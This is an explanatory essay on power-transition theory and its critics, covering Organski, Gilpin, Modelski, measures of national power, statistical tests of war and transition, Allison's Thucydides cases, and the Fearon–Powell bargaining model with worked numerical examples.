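# Power-transition theory and how rising powers behave once they believe they are strong

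## What is a power transition, and why do powers rise and decline?

Power-transition theory holds that major war is most likely when a rising state, dissatisfied with the existing international rules, draws close in strength to the state that leads the international order. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski published the theory in 1958 in his textbook *World Politics*. He and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* (1980), and a school of researchers has worked on it since. Many readers now meet the idea through the phrase "Thucydides Trap", named after the Greek historian who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power. Organski predicted China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States (Kim and Gates, 2015, *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*).

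Scholars now use "power transition" for the period in which a rising state approaches, and may overtake, the leading state in power. Organski also gave the phrase a narrower meaning, a single country's change as it industrialises and gains power. The two meanings are connected because he explained why one state overtakes another mainly by what happens inside each of them.

### The hierarchy of states

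*Power Transition Theory* (Tammen, Kugler and Lemke) starts from a hierarchy of nations that cooperate and compete to varying degrees. Many theories of international relations start instead from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. The hierarchy is usually pictured as a pyramid with the dominant power at the top. *Power Transitions* (Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, 2000) defines the dominant power as the state with the largest share of power resources: population, productivity, and political capacity (coherence and stability). Below it are the great powers, which are its potential rivals but also help maintain the system. Middle powers matter within their own regions, and small states make up the broad base.

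The dominant power did most to set the existing rules of trade, diplomacy and war, and its allies generally do well under them. Most great powers are therefore satisfied and support the leader. In this theory, a state is dissatisfied when it believes the existing order gives it less than its power entitles it to. Many weak states feel this way but can do little about it. The danger comes from the challenger, a great power that has grown since the rules were set and resents them. The P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* reprints a passage in which Organski writes that powerful, dissatisfied states are usually those that reached full power with "the benefits already allocated".

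In Organski's 1960s encyclopedia entry *Power Transition*, a rising power asks peacefully for a larger share of wealth and influence, the established powers offer too little, and the rising power turns to war. Organski also claimed that challengers had started the major wars of the previous hundred years when they were close to matching the leader's power but had not yet done so.

The theory depends on a challenger's dissatisfaction with the dominant order as well as on parity, or rough equality of power. The United States took over world leadership from Britain without a war between them, and Organski classed that as a challenge from inside the dominant order, unlike those of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which led competing orders. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory rely heavily on dissatisfaction, which is much harder to observe than economic output. If researchers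 treat going to war as proof that a state was dissatisfied, the theory can never be wrong. A fair test needs evidence of dissatisfaction from before the war.

### Why a large latecomer overtakes

Organski divided national growth into stages, though he noted that the real process is continuous. The first stage is potential power. Most people farm for subsistence, capital and technical skills are scarce, and the government is inefficient and asks little of the public except taxes. A country at this stage is weak compared with any industrial state. But if it has a large population, its potential may be enormous, and other governments may take that into account early. Organski thought India was already receiving some deference for the power it might have later.

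In the stage of transitional growth, the country industrialises. Productivity and income rise, and the population grows as death rates fall. Organski stressed politics as much as economics. The bureaucracy grows and becomes more efficient, the central government gains control over more of national life, and nationalist feeling is often strong. The country pulls further ahead of states that have not industrialised and gains on those that already have. His example was the Soviet Union, which he placed near the end of this stage.

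The last stage is power maturity, where Organski put the United States and western Europe. A country at this stage keeps getting richer and more efficient, but more slowly. Since power is relative, the country can, in his words, "lose simply by slowing down".

Population size determines which countries can overtake others. Total output is population multiplied by output per person, so a country with four times the leader's population matches the leader's total output once its people are a quarter as productive. A small country may become as rich per person as the leader and still never come close in total output. The leader cannot easily match a large latecomer's rapid growth, because it has already been through its own period of rapid growth.

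A worked example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that the challenger's economy is half the size of the leader's and grows at 6% a year, while the leader's grows at 2%. The number of years until they are equal is

t = ln(2) / ln(1.06 / 1.02) ≈ 0.693 / 0.0385 ≈ 18.

If the leader's output starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, and the challenger's starts at 50 and grows 6%, both reach about 143 after 18 years. At 4% growth, the challenger would need about 36 years to catch up. A challenger that starts at a tenth of the leader's output needs 60 years at the original rates, and few countries could keep up 6% growth for that long. If parity means anything between 80% and 120% of the leader's output, the challenger in the first example enters that range after about 12 years and leaves it after about 23, so the dangerous period lasts around a decade.

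The arithmetic assumes constant growth, but Organski's stages suggest that the challenger's growth should slow as it matures. The forecast date of overtaking therefore depends mostly on when the slowdown begins.

Later users of the theory sometimes forget the limits Organski set on it. He thought it applied from roughly 1750, when industrialisation began, until perhaps 2050, by which time he guessed the whole world would have industrialised. Each country industrialises once, so his account doesn't require the pattern to repeat for ever. He also allowed that automation might give mature nations "a further burst of power" and prolong their lead, though he expected automation to destroy the nation-state eventually.

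Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, argue that power transitions are very rare, seldom come from different rates of economic growth, and are more often the results of wars than the causes. If they are right, Organski's stages may describe economic development well but explain few changes in which state is most powerful. The answer depends heavily on which states a researcher includes and which measures of power they use.

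### The quarrel with balance-of-power theory

Organski was arguing against the older and more familiar balance-of-power theory. It holds that states combine against any state that threatens to become too strong, and that peace is safest when the opposing sides are about equal, because neither side can count on winning and so neither attacks. On this view, the danger comes from a state far more powerful than the others, because nobody can stop it.

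Organski argued the opposite. He thought the dominant state has little reason to attack because the existing order is already largely to its liking, and weaker states do not dare to. Rough equality is dangerous because it gives the dissatisfied side its first real chance of winning.

The two theories disagree more about who wants change than about the effects of strength. Organski's case for preponderance works only while the dominant power is content. A dominant power that expects to be much weaker in twenty years may have its own motive for fighting now, a central concern of the bargaining account of war. *The War Ledger* itself notes that a state's growth may frighten others into trying to reverse it by force, or that the growing state may use force to make its advantage permanent.

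Organski also doubted that balancing could still work in practice. He granted that it may have suited dynastic Europe before 1750, when many states had similar strength and kings gained power chiefly through diplomacy, alliances and conquest. Rivals could match such gains by finding allies of their own. But a state can become far stronger through industrial growth without taking anything from its neighbours, and rivals cannot undo that growth by changing alliances. He also thought that economic and military ties now bind states into blocs that they cannot leave without upheaval at home.

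For historical support he pointed to the century of British predominance from 1815 to 1914, which he took as proof that preponderance brings peace. This evidence is weaker than he made it sound. Britain itself fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s, and Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The century had no general war among all the great powers, but it is a single case with many possible explanations. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that scholars still disagree on whether an even distribution of power steadies the world or sets the conditions for global conflict. Kugler, one of its four authors, belongs to the power-transition school.

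### Why leaders decline

In Organski's account, the leading power declines because it matures and others catch up, not because it does anything in particular wrong. Other scholars have examined how leading might itself cause decline.

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, borrowed his reasoning from economics. A state tries to change the international system when its relative power grows or the cost of changing the system falls. It continues until the costs of further change equal the benefits, just as a firm expands until one more unit is no longer worth producing. As a state becomes stronger, each further gain in territory, trade or influence costs it less. But expansion eventually raises the cost of the next gain, through resistance from other states, distance and the difficulty of running a larger domain.

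In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin argues that once a leading state stops expanding, the cost of maintaining its position grows faster than its capacity to pay. It must finance troops, bases and support for allies every year, while rivals grow stronger without the same burden. A gap opens between the distribution of power and the distribution of territory, prestige and rules. In Gilpin's reading of history, a great war has usually closed that gap, and peaceful adjustment has been rare.

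Gilpin's rising state is motivated by calculation rather than by the grievance that drives Organski's challenger. It sees growing benefits and falling costs in changing the system. It could be mistaken, so Gilpin's account leaves room for a state that acts because it believes it has become strong, whether or not it has.

He offered generalisations from history rather than tested hypotheses, disclaimed any "laws of change", and held that major political changes come from unique and unpredictable combinations of events. A weakness of his account is that, unless someone can measure the costs and benefits of expansion separately from the expansion itself, one can always say afterwards that a state stopped because costs and benefits had become equal.

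The historian Paul Kennedy gave a related explanation in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). According to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign-policy group, Kennedy argued that a great power needs an economy with a large surplus that it can turn into military force. When economic change erodes that surplus but the commitments remain, the state becomes overextended and vulnerable to its rivals, a condition widely known as imperial overstretch. Critics have faulted the book for misjudging the late Cold War, because Kennedy warned of American overstretch and the Soviet Union collapsed within four years. I think that failure hurts his diagnosis more than the mechanism he proposed, since the Soviet Union spent very heavily on arms from a weak economy, as the mechanism describes. But it shows how hard it is to tell which of two burdened powers is nearer its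 limit.

Gilpin and Kennedy leave the timing of decline open, but the political scientist George Modelski proposed a "long cycle" of world leadership lasting about a century. In his scheme, as Joshua Goldstein describes it in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, written in the 1980s, four states have taken turns keeping order in the global system since about 1500, with Britain doing so twice. Each turn began with a generation of "global war".

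| Global war | World power that emerged | Years since the start of the previous global war |
|---|---|---|
| 1494–1517 | Portugal | – |
| 1579–1609 | Netherlands | 85 |
| 1688–1713 | Britain | 109 |
| 1792–1815 | Britain | 104 |
| 1914–1945 | United States | 122 |

In the first phase after the war, the world power leads. In the second, its authority loses legitimacy, and in the third, power spreads to competitors until another global war begins. In this scheme, the next leader comes from the coalition that defeats the challenger, as happened when Spain, France (twice) and Germany bid for leadership and lost.

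Scholars have most doubted the regular length of Modelski's cycles, with good reason. Five wars give only four intervals, and those range from 85 to 122 years. Even this degree of regularity depends on Modelski's decisions to merge the two world wars into one conflict, split Britain's long predominance in two, and leave out the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648. His list of leaders is also open to dispute. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein regarded Spain, not Portugal, as dominant in the sixteenth century.

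Goldstein's main objection is that Modelski did not explain why a cycle should last a hundred years. Modelski had tied each cycle to two "long waves", slow upswings and downswings of the world economy that last about half a century, with alternating bursts of political and economic innovation. Goldstein asks why a cycle should contain two waves rather than one or three, and how innovation would make an international order decay in a century. He also notes that Modelski's dates for the waves after 1890 do not match those of most other scholars. By 1984 Modelski was treating the political cycle and the economic waves as separate processes. He also suggested that a peaceful procedure might one day replace war in selecting the leading power, much as elections select leaders inside states. The long cycle is best read as a way of arranging five centuries of history, and it gives no sound basis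 for predicting when the next great war will come.

### How scholars measure power

Every claim about parity depends on a measure of power, and the common measures give very different answers about who has overtaken whom.

Organski favoured total national output as a measure of power because he reasoned that a government can turn money into whatever it needs. Researchers now use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. They can convert it into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which corrects for the lower prices of many goods and services in poorer countries. The correction makes China's economy look much larger.

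The political scientist David Singer introduced the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which combines six quantities: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is the simple average of its shares of the six world totals. The index therefore favors large countries, because population, troops and steel count in full even when the people are poor or the army is outdated.

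Michael Beckley objects to gross totals of both kinds. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he proposes measuring net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities, because a populous country has to feed, police and care for its people before it can spend anything abroad. His rough estimate of net resources is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. Suppose the challenger in the worked example above has four times the leader's population throughout. When the two economies draw level after 18 years, the challenger has only a quarter of the leader's net resources by this estimate. It reaches equality when its economy is twice as large as the leader's, so using this measure instead of GDP delays the transition by another 18 years.

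The real figures for China and the United States differ just as widely. Fisunoglu and colleagues compared several measures from 1980 onwards. One was surplus domestic product, which subtracts a subsistence allowance of $3 a day per person from GDP. Another was their own measure, which weights GDP by a government's ability to raise taxes and mobilise its people.

| Measure | When China draws level with the United States |
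|---|---|
| CINC | 1995 |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | About 2015 |
| Surplus domestic product | About the same time as GDP at purchasing power parity |
| GDP weighted by political capacity | Close to parity around 2019 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | Not reached by 2021 |

Fisunoglu and colleagues reject the CINC result that China overtook the United States in 1995, because few people would say that it did. They add that the index greatly exaggerated Soviet strength before 1990 because it gave so much weight to military spending. Both complaints are persuasive, but they judge a measure by whether it agrees with what informed people already think, and a measure that must pass that test is of little use for correcting their views. The team prefers its own index on similar grounds, saying that it best reflects reality.

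They also object to lowering a country's power score because it is poor, as surplus domestic product does, and the objection applies equally to Beckley's approach. North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam but mobilised its people more effectively. Beckley's approach seems better suited to a long technological competition or to projecting power across an ocean, where spare wealth matters most. It may understate what a poor but well-organised state can do close to home.

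A more basic criticism is that no single number can measure national power. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, accepts that aggregate scores can help scholars who study broad historical patterns, but regards their use in foreign policy as a category mistake. Power is the capacity to get one's way with a particular opponent over a particular issue, and warships, patents and diplomats have no common unit, so any weighting of them is arbitrary. GDP has its own problems. When Nigeria revised its statistics in 2014, its GDP rose by 89%, but no serious scholar concluded that its power had nearly doubled. Kitchen would rather assess one domain at a time, such as finance or technology, and then use simulations to see what an advantage there could achieve against a resisting opponent.

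Researchers can still use these measures to test Organski's theory despite this criticism, provided that they state which measure and threshold they use and check whether the result holds when either changes. The criticism matters more for studying how leaders behave, because governments also read rankings, and a leader can choose a figure that makes the country look strong or one that causes alarm. Kitchen argues that decision-makers often misjudge their country's position less than what that position will let them do, because they expect their capabilities to produce results and underestimate the other side's will and ingenuity.

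## How often have power transitions ended in war?

In the first systematic test of the theory, half of the cases in which one leading power overtook another ended in a major war. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler paired the strongest great powers since about 1860, which they called contenders, and compared the two states' national output in each pair over successive periods.

| Power within the pair | Cases | Major wars |
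|---|---|---|
| One state clearly stronger | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, and one state overtakes the other | 10 | 5 |

In these data, wars occurred only when two states were at parity and one overtook the other. If the five wars had been distributed at random among the 20 cases, all five would have fallen among the overtaking cases less than 2% of the time.

That figure makes the evidence look firmer than it is. If better data moved one of the warring pairs out of the overtaking row, the figure would rise to about 10%. The four cases of preponderance prove very little. A quarter of all the pairs fought, and at that rate four pairs would all stay at peace about a third of the time. Organski and Kugler warned that they had few cases. They also had no measure of dissatisfaction, so they tested only the part of the theory about power. Five overtakings passed peacefully,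 but the table does not show whether those challengers were satisfied, as the theory predicts, or resentful but unwilling to fight, which would count against the theory.

The book also changed the theory's account of when war begins. In 1958 Organski had expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but he and Kugler found that it attacked after moving ahead. Jack Levy, reviewing a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticises the theory, points out that the theory's supporters have still not settled the question (DiCicco, Chong et al., 2020, in *H-Diplo*). In 2000 Tammen and his co-authors wrote that the risk of war rises before the overtaking and falls afterwards. A theory that allows for war at any point in the transition is hard to refute. Levy also thinks that researchers have given too little attention to which side starts the war.

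### Later statistical tests

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, objected to Organski and Kugler's procedure and repeated the test with different data on national power. They found a link between overtaking and war among great powers in general as well as among contenders, the only group in which Organski and Kugler had found one.

Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most about twenty years long, and listed every pair of great powers in each. They treated two states as equal if their shares of total capability differed by 20% or less, then checked whether the two had fought.

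| Power within the pair | All great powers: pairs that fought | Three or four strongest: pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| One state overtook the other | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

The share of pairs that fought was twice as high when one state overtook the other, and three times as high among the strongest states. The link survived when Houweling and Siccama narrowed their definition of equality to 10% and then to 5%. Equal pairs without an overtaking fought about as often as unequal ones, so equality by itself seems neither to prevent war nor to make it more likely. This fits poorly with both of the theories that Organski contrasted.

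However, most pairs in which one state overtook the other stayed at peace, and in 21 of the 33 pairs that fought, neither state had overtaken the other. Levy concludes that a transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, though he adds that it could still strongly affect the odds of war. This contradicts Organski and Kugler, who had called a transition a necessary condition for war between contenders. Tadeusz Kugler, who defends the theory in the same roundtable, describes its early claim more modestly, as the view that a transition is the situation most likely to produce a war.

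The evidence is also weaker than a count of 119 pairs suggests. A single world war adds a warring pair for every two great powers on opposite sides, so the 33 warring pairs come from far fewer wars. Houweling and Siccama matched an overtaking with a war if both fell within the same period, so in some pairs the war may have come first. Lebow and Valentino's argument that wars cause transitions more often than transitions cause wars applies to such cases.

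The results also depend on the coding rules of Houweling and Siccama, who called their own design "rather primitive". They recorded an overtaking when a state joined the list of great powers with a higher score than an existing member, as the United States did in 1900 and China did in 1950. The Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought American and British ones, appears to count as a transition war partly for this reason.

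de Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, checked how far the result depended on such choices. They reran the analysis with GDP and with the CINC index, and varied the list of great powers. They still found substantial support for the theory, but its strength depended heavily on the measure and on the cases.

Overtaking may not be the best predictor of war in Houweling and Siccama's own data. They also tested the political scientist Charles Doran's idea that states are prone to war at turning points in their relative power, meaning peaks, low points, and moments when growth or decline changes pace. Among the strongest powers, all 11 pairs that fought had such a turning point. But a rule that counts so many kinds of change is easy to satisfy, and 20 of the 36 pairs had a turning point.

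All of these tests compare two states at a time, although states rarely plan to fight alone. Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), found that researchers must count the support a state can expect from its allies as well as its own capabilities. A declining power often looks for allies, so the real transition may come years after the rising state has passed it in national resources. Kim and Morrow also doubt that the moment of equality is especially important. In their view, a predictable rise should have the same effect on a state's demands whether it takes the state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength.

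They also challenge the claim that transitions cause major wars at all. They argue that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so a transition can cause only a small war, which becomes large if other powers join. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Houweling and Siccama reached a similar view from their own data. They suggest that a war between two states spreads when power is dispersed and no state is strong enough to stop it, and they note that in both 1914 and 1939 Britain's share of great-power capability was at its lowest since 1816.

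Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tested the theory beyond the great powers. They reasoned that each region has its own small hierarchy, with a local leader and local rules that a rising neighbour may resent. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), a master's thesis at MIT, describes how they drew the regions. They assumed that a state's power fades with distance, adjusted for how many miles a day an army could cover on the terrain, which they estimated from documents such as missionary records. States that could reach one another belonged to the same hierarchy. Lemke and Werner began with South America, and Lemke later covered most of the world outside Europe and North America. He found that transitions helped to explain war there too. This matters because Organski did not have these countries in mind when he devised the theory. The regional borders are open to dispute.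 For example, Lemke put China and India in separate hierarchies because of the Himalayas, and so missed their war of 1962.

Lemke and Werner also tried to measure dissatisfaction, which Organski and Kugler had not done, by looking for unusually fast military build-ups by the challenger. Other researchers compared a state's alliances with those of the dominant power, on the assumption that a satisfied state has similar friends. Both signs are visible before a war, as a fair test requires. But a state may also arm because it is frightened or has already decided to fight, so a link between build-ups and war may reflect preparation more than grievance. DiCicco notes that even J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the roundtable, concedes that researchers have not fully solved this problem.

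Fogg's own test covers nearly every pair of states from 1821 to 2001, with more than 571,000 observations. He found that war was more likely when relative power changed quickly, and that the dissatisfied state did not usually provoke it. The second finding conflicts with the theory, in which the challenger is the attacker, but it deserves some caution because it comes from a student thesis and relies on the disputed CINC index.

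The clearest negative result comes from Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010), which lists wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers and finds no support for power-transition theory. Rising and dominant powers rarely fought each other. Both preferred to attack weak states or former great powers in decline, and they fought for standing more often than for security or wealth.

Part of the disagreement comes from Lebow's definitions. He defines rising powers as states still seeking recognition as great powers, whereas Organski's challenger already is one. Lebow treats imperial Germany as a great power seeking hegemony, so a war that Organski would cite as his leading example does not count as an attack by a rising state. Still, Lebow agrees with Kim and Morrow that almost all general wars began as limited wars that those who started them failed to contain.

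### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known figure is 12 wars in 16 cases, from Graham Allison of Harvard. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists rivalries from the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Allison's team relied on historians' accounts rather than a numerical threshold for parity, and recorded whether each rivalry led to war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany since 1990.

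Allison's 75% is not comparable with Houweling and Siccama's 46%, because they asked whether two states fought within a period of about twenty years, while Allison followed some rivalries for much longer. His entry for the Hapsburgs and the Ottoman Empire covers wars from 1526 to 1699. By Lebow's count, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so two strong neighbours would probably have fought at some point in such a long period whether or not either was rising. Allison has no comparison group of rivals whose relative power stayed the same, so we cannot tell how much of the 75% is due to power transitions.

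Allison's choice of rising and ruling powers raises further doubts. The Hapsburgs appear as the rising power against France in wars from 1519 to 1559 and as the ruling power against the Ottomans from 1526, so they hold both roles for more than thirty years. What the rivals contest also varies, from world trade to land power in western Europe or control of the Baltic coast, whereas Organski's challengers all contest the rules of a single order. Sweden, Allison's challenger to the Hapsburgs, joined the Thirty Years' War in 1630, twelve years after it began with a revolt in Bohemia. England fought the Dutch Republic several times between 1652 and 1674, but the Belfer Center itself concludes that the Dutch remained dominant.

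The count of 12 wars also does not separate those started by the ruling power from those started by the rising power. King Francis I of France, the ruling power, started the fighting with the Hapsburgs by pushing his allies to invade their lands. Sweden, a rising power, landed its army in Germany. The total does not show which pattern is more common, and a government needs to know that if it wants to prevent the next war.

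Besides objecting to the coding, Chan argues that Allison leaves too little room for choice and chance, misreads Thucydides and never measures power precisely. He also fears that constant talk of a dangerous transition could make leaders behave as though war were coming. Levy calls Chan's book the most thorough critique of Allison so far.

DiCicco, who has compared Allison's work with the older research in detail, considers power-transition theory more sophisticated and suggests that Allison has not properly acknowledged his large debt to it. He describes Allison's argument as a kind of folk wisdom with loose historical support. Tadeusz Kugler goes further and sees it as a popular rewriting of *The War Ledger*, with nearly the same countries but without that book's definitions and measurements. Of these complaints about credit and measurement, only the second bears on whether Allison is right.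 A reader can recalculate Houweling and Siccama's result with a different threshold, but cannot do the same with Allison's.

Allison replies that he never claimed war was inevitable, and that he uses the peaceful cases to show how leaders escaped it. He answers the charge of selection by saying that his team included every case it could find since 1500 and did not draw a sample. The project also invites readers to propose more cases for a second phase. His first reply is fair, and Ja Ian Chong, another reviewer in the roundtable, observes that Chan and Allison both want to avert a war and believe that statecraft can do so. His second reply does not answer the objection, because critics dispute the rule for deciding what counts as a case. The case file is useful as a set of histories to compare, but 12 in 16 is not an estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China.

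### Britain and the United States

The United States overtook Britain peacefully, which is the hardest case for any simple version of the theory to explain. American output passed that of Britain itself in the 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. Researchers date the change differently. Houweling and Siccama do not count the United States as a great power until 1900. Lebow and Valentino rank states by GDP multiplied by population, and by that measure the United States took the lead from Russia, not Britain, in 1895.

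Organski attributed the peace to the Americans' satisfaction with the existing order. Rauch (2018) argues in *Realism and Power Transition Theory* that this explanation works only if satisfaction does not depend on a state's power, because otherwise the theory becomes circular. The question is whether an observer in about 1895, who did not know that peace would last, would have called the United States satisfied.

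Some evidence supports Organski. Americans traded heavily with Britain, borrowed its capital, and did not want to build a rival set of alliances. Their army was tiny by European standards. But the United States also protected its industry with high tariffs while Britain practised free trade, and it claimed special authority over the western hemisphere. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration of the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and made clear that the United States might otherwise enforce its own line. If Britain had refused and war had followed, historians would now cite that demand as proof that the United States was dissatisfied.

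Britain accepted arbitration, and in 1901 it also gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. These concessions were easy for Britain to make because it had stronger reasons to worry about Germany, France and Russia, which were much closer to home. American contentment was therefore partly a result of British policy. This fits Organski's account, in which wars begin when the established powers offer a rising state too little. But it makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because the outcome then depends on what the dominant power will concede, which nobody can predict from the challenger's attitude. "Satisfaction" helps explain American aims in world trade and finance, but calling the United States satisfied in the western hemisphere mostly restates the fact that Britain gave way.

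Distance, a common language and elected governments on both sides may also have helped, but one case is not enough to show which of them mattered. Lebow does not consider the case an exception. He argues that established powers usually accommodated rising ones, as they did Prussia and Russia in the eighteenth century, Germany after 1870 and Japan after 1905. But Germany and Japan later fought several of the powers that had recognised them, so accommodation may only have postponed the conflict.

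### A record mostly from before nuclear weapons

Nearly all the wars in these counts began before 1945. Organski held that nuclear weapons did not deter war and that his theory still applied. Few great powers have fought each other since 1945, but great-power war began to decline much earlier. By Lebow's count, the share of years in which great powers were at war fell from 95% in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to 71% in the eighteenth, and to 29% between 1815 and 1914. He attributes the decline to ideas about what war can achieve, not to weapons.

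Researchers disagree about whether the Cold War tested the theory, and whether it counts as an exception or a success depends on the measure of power. In Houweling and Siccama's data, the United States, the Soviet Union and China all went through transitions between 1966 and 1975 without fighting another leading power, which Houweling and Siccama attribute to nuclear deterrence. *The Continuation of History* (Lemke 1997) finds the long peace after 1945 consistent with power-transition theory. Measured by total output, the Soviet Union never came close to the United States, so the theory would have predicted peace even without nuclear weapons.

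Both of Allison's cases since 1945 ended without war, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion. Suppose three pairs of nuclear-armed states had gone through a transition, each with the 46% risk of war that Houweling and Siccama found. If the outcomes were independent, there would be about a one-in-six chance that all three pairs stayed at peace.

The better argument for a nuclear effect is that nuclear weapons make it obvious in advance that a war would be enormously destructive. In Kim and Morrow's model, a war during a power shift becomes less likely as its expected cost rises. Nuclear weapons should therefore discourage a challenger from planning the kind of war for leadership that Organski imagined. They give less protection against a local war that draws in the great powers one at a time. In 1950 North Korea invaded the South, American forces intervened, and by the end of the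 year they were fighting Chinese troops, although the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none.

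## Why can a rising state and a declining state fail to strike a bargain?

Counts of past wars show how often rising and leading states have fought, but not why their governments did not settle instead. War destroys lives and wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. They could agree in advance on whatever division they expect a war to produce, and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the failure to reach such an agreement as the central puzzle about war. The bargaining model of war, which builds on this puzzle, is now a leading account of why shifts in power are dangerous.

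In the simplest version, states A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer peace to war under any division that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. If A has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

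This result rules out some familiar explanations for war. Expecting to gain more than it loses doesn't explain why a state fights, because a bargain could have given it the gain without the loss. Without a world government, nobody stops states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they choose something so destructive.

Fearon finds two explanations that hold up, one of which is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival does not, and has reason to bluff, so the rival may reject an offer it should have accepted. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan had no good way to convince Russia of the quality of its forces. The Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

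The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that this accounts for some wars that private information explains badly. In the usual models of private information, a satisfied state that knew exactly what its opponent wanted would always rather concede than fight. But in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate a German demand for land in the east.

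Powell also treats disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne or a holy site, as commitment problems. Two states could settle such a dispute by drawing lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

### How a shift in power undoes a deal

Suppose two states share a stream of benefits and both know that one of them will soon be much stronger. The declining state could attack now, while its chances are good. To prevent this, the rising state must offer at least as much as the declining state expects from war. One period's benefits may not be enough, in which case the rising state must also promise a share of later benefits. But once it is stronger, it will have no reason to give as much as it promised, and no court can make it do so. The declining state foresees this, so it attacks now.

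Suppose the benefits are worth 1 in each period and both states have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a benefit one period away at 0.9 of the same benefit today. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 1 and gives the winner the entire stream from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.3 from the next period onwards.

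If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most all of this period's benefit, worth 1, plus whatever the rising state leaves it afterwards. From the next period, the rising state could get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 4 for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the declining state, less than the 6 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

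| | Chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | Chance falls from 0.7 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's value from war now | 6 | 6 |
| Rising state's value from war next period | 6 | 2.5 |
| Most it will leave the declining state from then on | 4 | 7.5 |
| Most that peace can give the declining state today | 4.6 | 7.75 |
| Result | War | A bargain exists |

Even in the first case, both sides would prefer some divisions to war. War now gives the declining state 6 and the rising state 2, so a split of 7 and 3 would be better for both. To deliver the 7, the rising state would have to give up everything in the first period and about 6.7 of the 10 in each later period. It would then be keeping 3.3 when war would give it 6, so both sides can see that it would break its promise.

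With these numbers, war becomes unavoidable if the declining state's chance of winning falls below about 0.46, a drop of 24 percentage points in one period. Powell gives the general condition. Write M for what each state can secure by fighting and B for the value of the whole stream. No peaceful bargain can hold if

0.9 × M<sub>rising</sub>(next period) − M<sub>rising</sub>(now) > B − [M<sub>rising</sub>(now) + M<sub>declining</sub>(now)].

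The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the first case, the shift is 5.4 − 2 = 3.4 and the saving is 10 − 8 = 2. In the second, the shift is only 0.25.

This condition does not depend on parity. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.9 to 0.6, it would still be the stronger side. But it would attack, because war now would give it a payoff of 8 and peace at most 7.3. This agrees with Kim and Morrow's doubts about the moment of equality, and with the link Fogg found between rapid shifts in power and war.

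The rising state does better by waiting. Fighting now gives it 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. If it concedes all of this period's benefit, it can still count on 6 from the next period, worth 5.4 today. It should therefore make whatever concessions keep the peace until it is stronger. On this arithmetic, the early attack that Organski first expected would be a mistake, so aggression by a state that is still rising needs further explanation.

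### What the declining state fears

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger in future. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, not the later attack that people often assume it fears. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to press the Americans for concessions.

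The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the next period rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to attack now. But the rising state knows that, when the time comes, the declining state will be better off giving way than fighting.

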